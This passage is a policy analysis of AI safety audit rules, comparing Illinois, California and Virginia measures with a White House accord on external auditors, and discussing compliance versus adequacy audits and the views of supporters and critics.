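The accord originally had no deadlines. Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, reports that the companies agreed to several with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. SpaceX is on the December list, although Elon Musk had signed the accord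 for xAI.

The companies are thus due to hire auditors a month before they need to have the standards the auditors will presumably use. Hiring early is fine in itself, but an auditor who helps write the standards will later be checking their own work. As Stan points out, there is no deadline for completing the audits. The December list also does not require companies to publish a report or give auditors any particular access. Desai's complaint that the accord leaves auditors' qualifications and independence undefined therefore still applies. Since an "evaluator" is enough, a company could perhaps meet the December deadline with a short contract to test one model.

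### The five measures compared

| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 | Virginia HB 797 | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | Auditors of compliance with state law | Auditors that want IVO status | A legislative commission | Six companies |
| What auditors examine | Compliance with the act and internal controls | Controls needed to comply with state law | Risks of an AI system or model | Nothing yet | Whether internal controls work |
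| Criteria | The act and the developer's own framework | State law and industry standards | Methods proposed by the IVO | Under study | Not yet set; companies' minimum standards due in January |
| Who may audit | An independent firm with relevant expertise | Registered auditors | Auditors designated by the state | Licensing may be studied | An independent auditor or evaluator |
| What must be published | A summary and a redacted report | Auditors' registration details | The state's requirements and criteria | No audit reports | No audit reports in the December list |
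| Main date | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 | 1 January 2028 | 1 November 2026 | 31 December 2026 |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Removal from the register | Loss of IVO status | None | None |

Only Illinois's measure combines a mandatory audit, a published report and a fine. The White House Accord sets the earliest date for hiring auditors but has the weakest means of enforcement.

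### Compliance with a safety plan or adequacy of the plan

An auditor can check whether a developer followed its safety plan or whether the plan is good enough, and a developer can do well on one and badly on the other.

Suppose Larkfield's framework allows its model to give usable answers to at most 0.5% of a fixed set of hacking requests, but version 3.1 gives them to 1.8%. Under the Illinois act, an auditor would have to report a material deviation, and the attorney general could seek a fine.

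Larkfield then raises its limit to 2%. It has to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's permission. At the next audit, the same model, with the same 1.8% result, complies. An auditor judging the plan's adequacy would ask how much damage those 18 answers could do, why Larkfield needed a higher limit, and whether real attackers would do better than the test requests did.

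The Illinois audit is mainly about compliance. Under the act, the developer reviews the "adequacy" of its safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company. The auditor checks whether the developer has a process for that review and follows it. The assessment of internal controls goes somewhat further, because an auditor could find that the head of safety has no power to delay a launch. The auditor doesn't have to give an opinion on whether 2% is too high.

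California's AB 1405 also leans towards compliance. Auditors must report whether the client followed its internal safety standards, where these fall within the audit's scope, though they also suggest remedies for deficiencies. SB 813 comes closer to assessing adequacy because IVOs must be able to assess the risks themselves. Virginia's study concerns standards that reflect best practice for preventing harm, so a future scheme there could compare a developer's safeguards with an outside standard.

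The accord falls between the two. An auditor who assesses whether a control is "working" has to look at results as well as paperwork, but for now each company can set its own target for those results. If Larkfield's filter blocks 85% of dangerous answers, it meets a target of 80% but misses one of 95%.

Compliance audits are still worth having. Outsiders could not check whether AI companies kept many of the voluntary commitments they made to the White House in 2023, but an auditor with access to internal records could. Compliance is also easier to judge than whether a level of risk is acceptable, a question on which two competent auditors could reasonably disagree.

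Compliance audits can penalise developers for ambitious plans, because a developer that promises twenty specific tests has many more ways to fail than one that promises only "appropriate testing". Illinois reduces this problem by requiring frameworks to cover ten subjects and by making them public, so that researchers can compare them and criticise the vague ones. It could go further by asking auditors to state which of a developer's limits they consider unjustified, without making that opinion grounds for a fine. Readers would then learn about a weak plan even while experts disagreed about the right limit.

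### Supporters and critics

Some companies that would have to undergo outside verification support it. OpenAI's proposed federal framework includes third-party audits, and its president, Greg Brockman, signed the accord. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Illinois legislators clarified auditors' qualifications, the contents of the audit and the protection of company secrets in response to concerns from Anthropic and others, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Clearer rules also help auditors, but a company likely to be audited influenced their terms.

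Fathom, which a California Senate Rules Committee analysis names as the source of SB 813, argues that AI companies cannot be trusted to assess their own systems. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a system in which the government sets safety standards, licensed private organisations compete to check whether AI systems meet them, and companies that volunteer gain public trust and more legal certainty. Competition could encourage better and cheaper tests, but unless the state inspects the verifiers' work, it could also reward the most lenient verifier, as it did among Gujarat's pollution auditors.

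The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, objects to fragmented standards. Levi and colleagues describe an emerging patchwork of state laws. Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois legislature passes landmark AI safety bill* notes that the audit requirement was contentious among some industry groups. If five states each demanded a separate audit of Larkfield, the company could afford the fees, but the audits would occupy many of the few people qualified to do them. The auditors might also apply five different definitions of a serious incident to the same event.

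This objection mostly concerns future laws, because only Illinois currently requires the audits. The Illinois act also allows for a single national system. If the emergency agency designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent rules on catastrophic risk, incident reporting and independent audits, a developer can comply with that instead. California's agency must likewise try to accept audits done for similar purposes elsewhere. The objection therefore gives states a good reason to recognise one another's audits, but it is a weak argument against requiring audits at all.

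Others doubt the commitments will achieve much. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the obligations OpenAI's federal proposal presents as a list are really a sequence, in which audits and other requirements depend on steps that OpenAI left unstated.

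The same criticism applies to the accord, since its auditors can't reach a meaningful conclusion until someone sets the standards and gives them access. Basu's summary is a little harsh, because an audit by an outsider who reports to independent directors is more than self-policing, but that doesn't mean the public can rely on the auditor. A company could answer the sceptics by publishing its auditor's name, the terms of access and all the criteria in January, before anyone knows the results.
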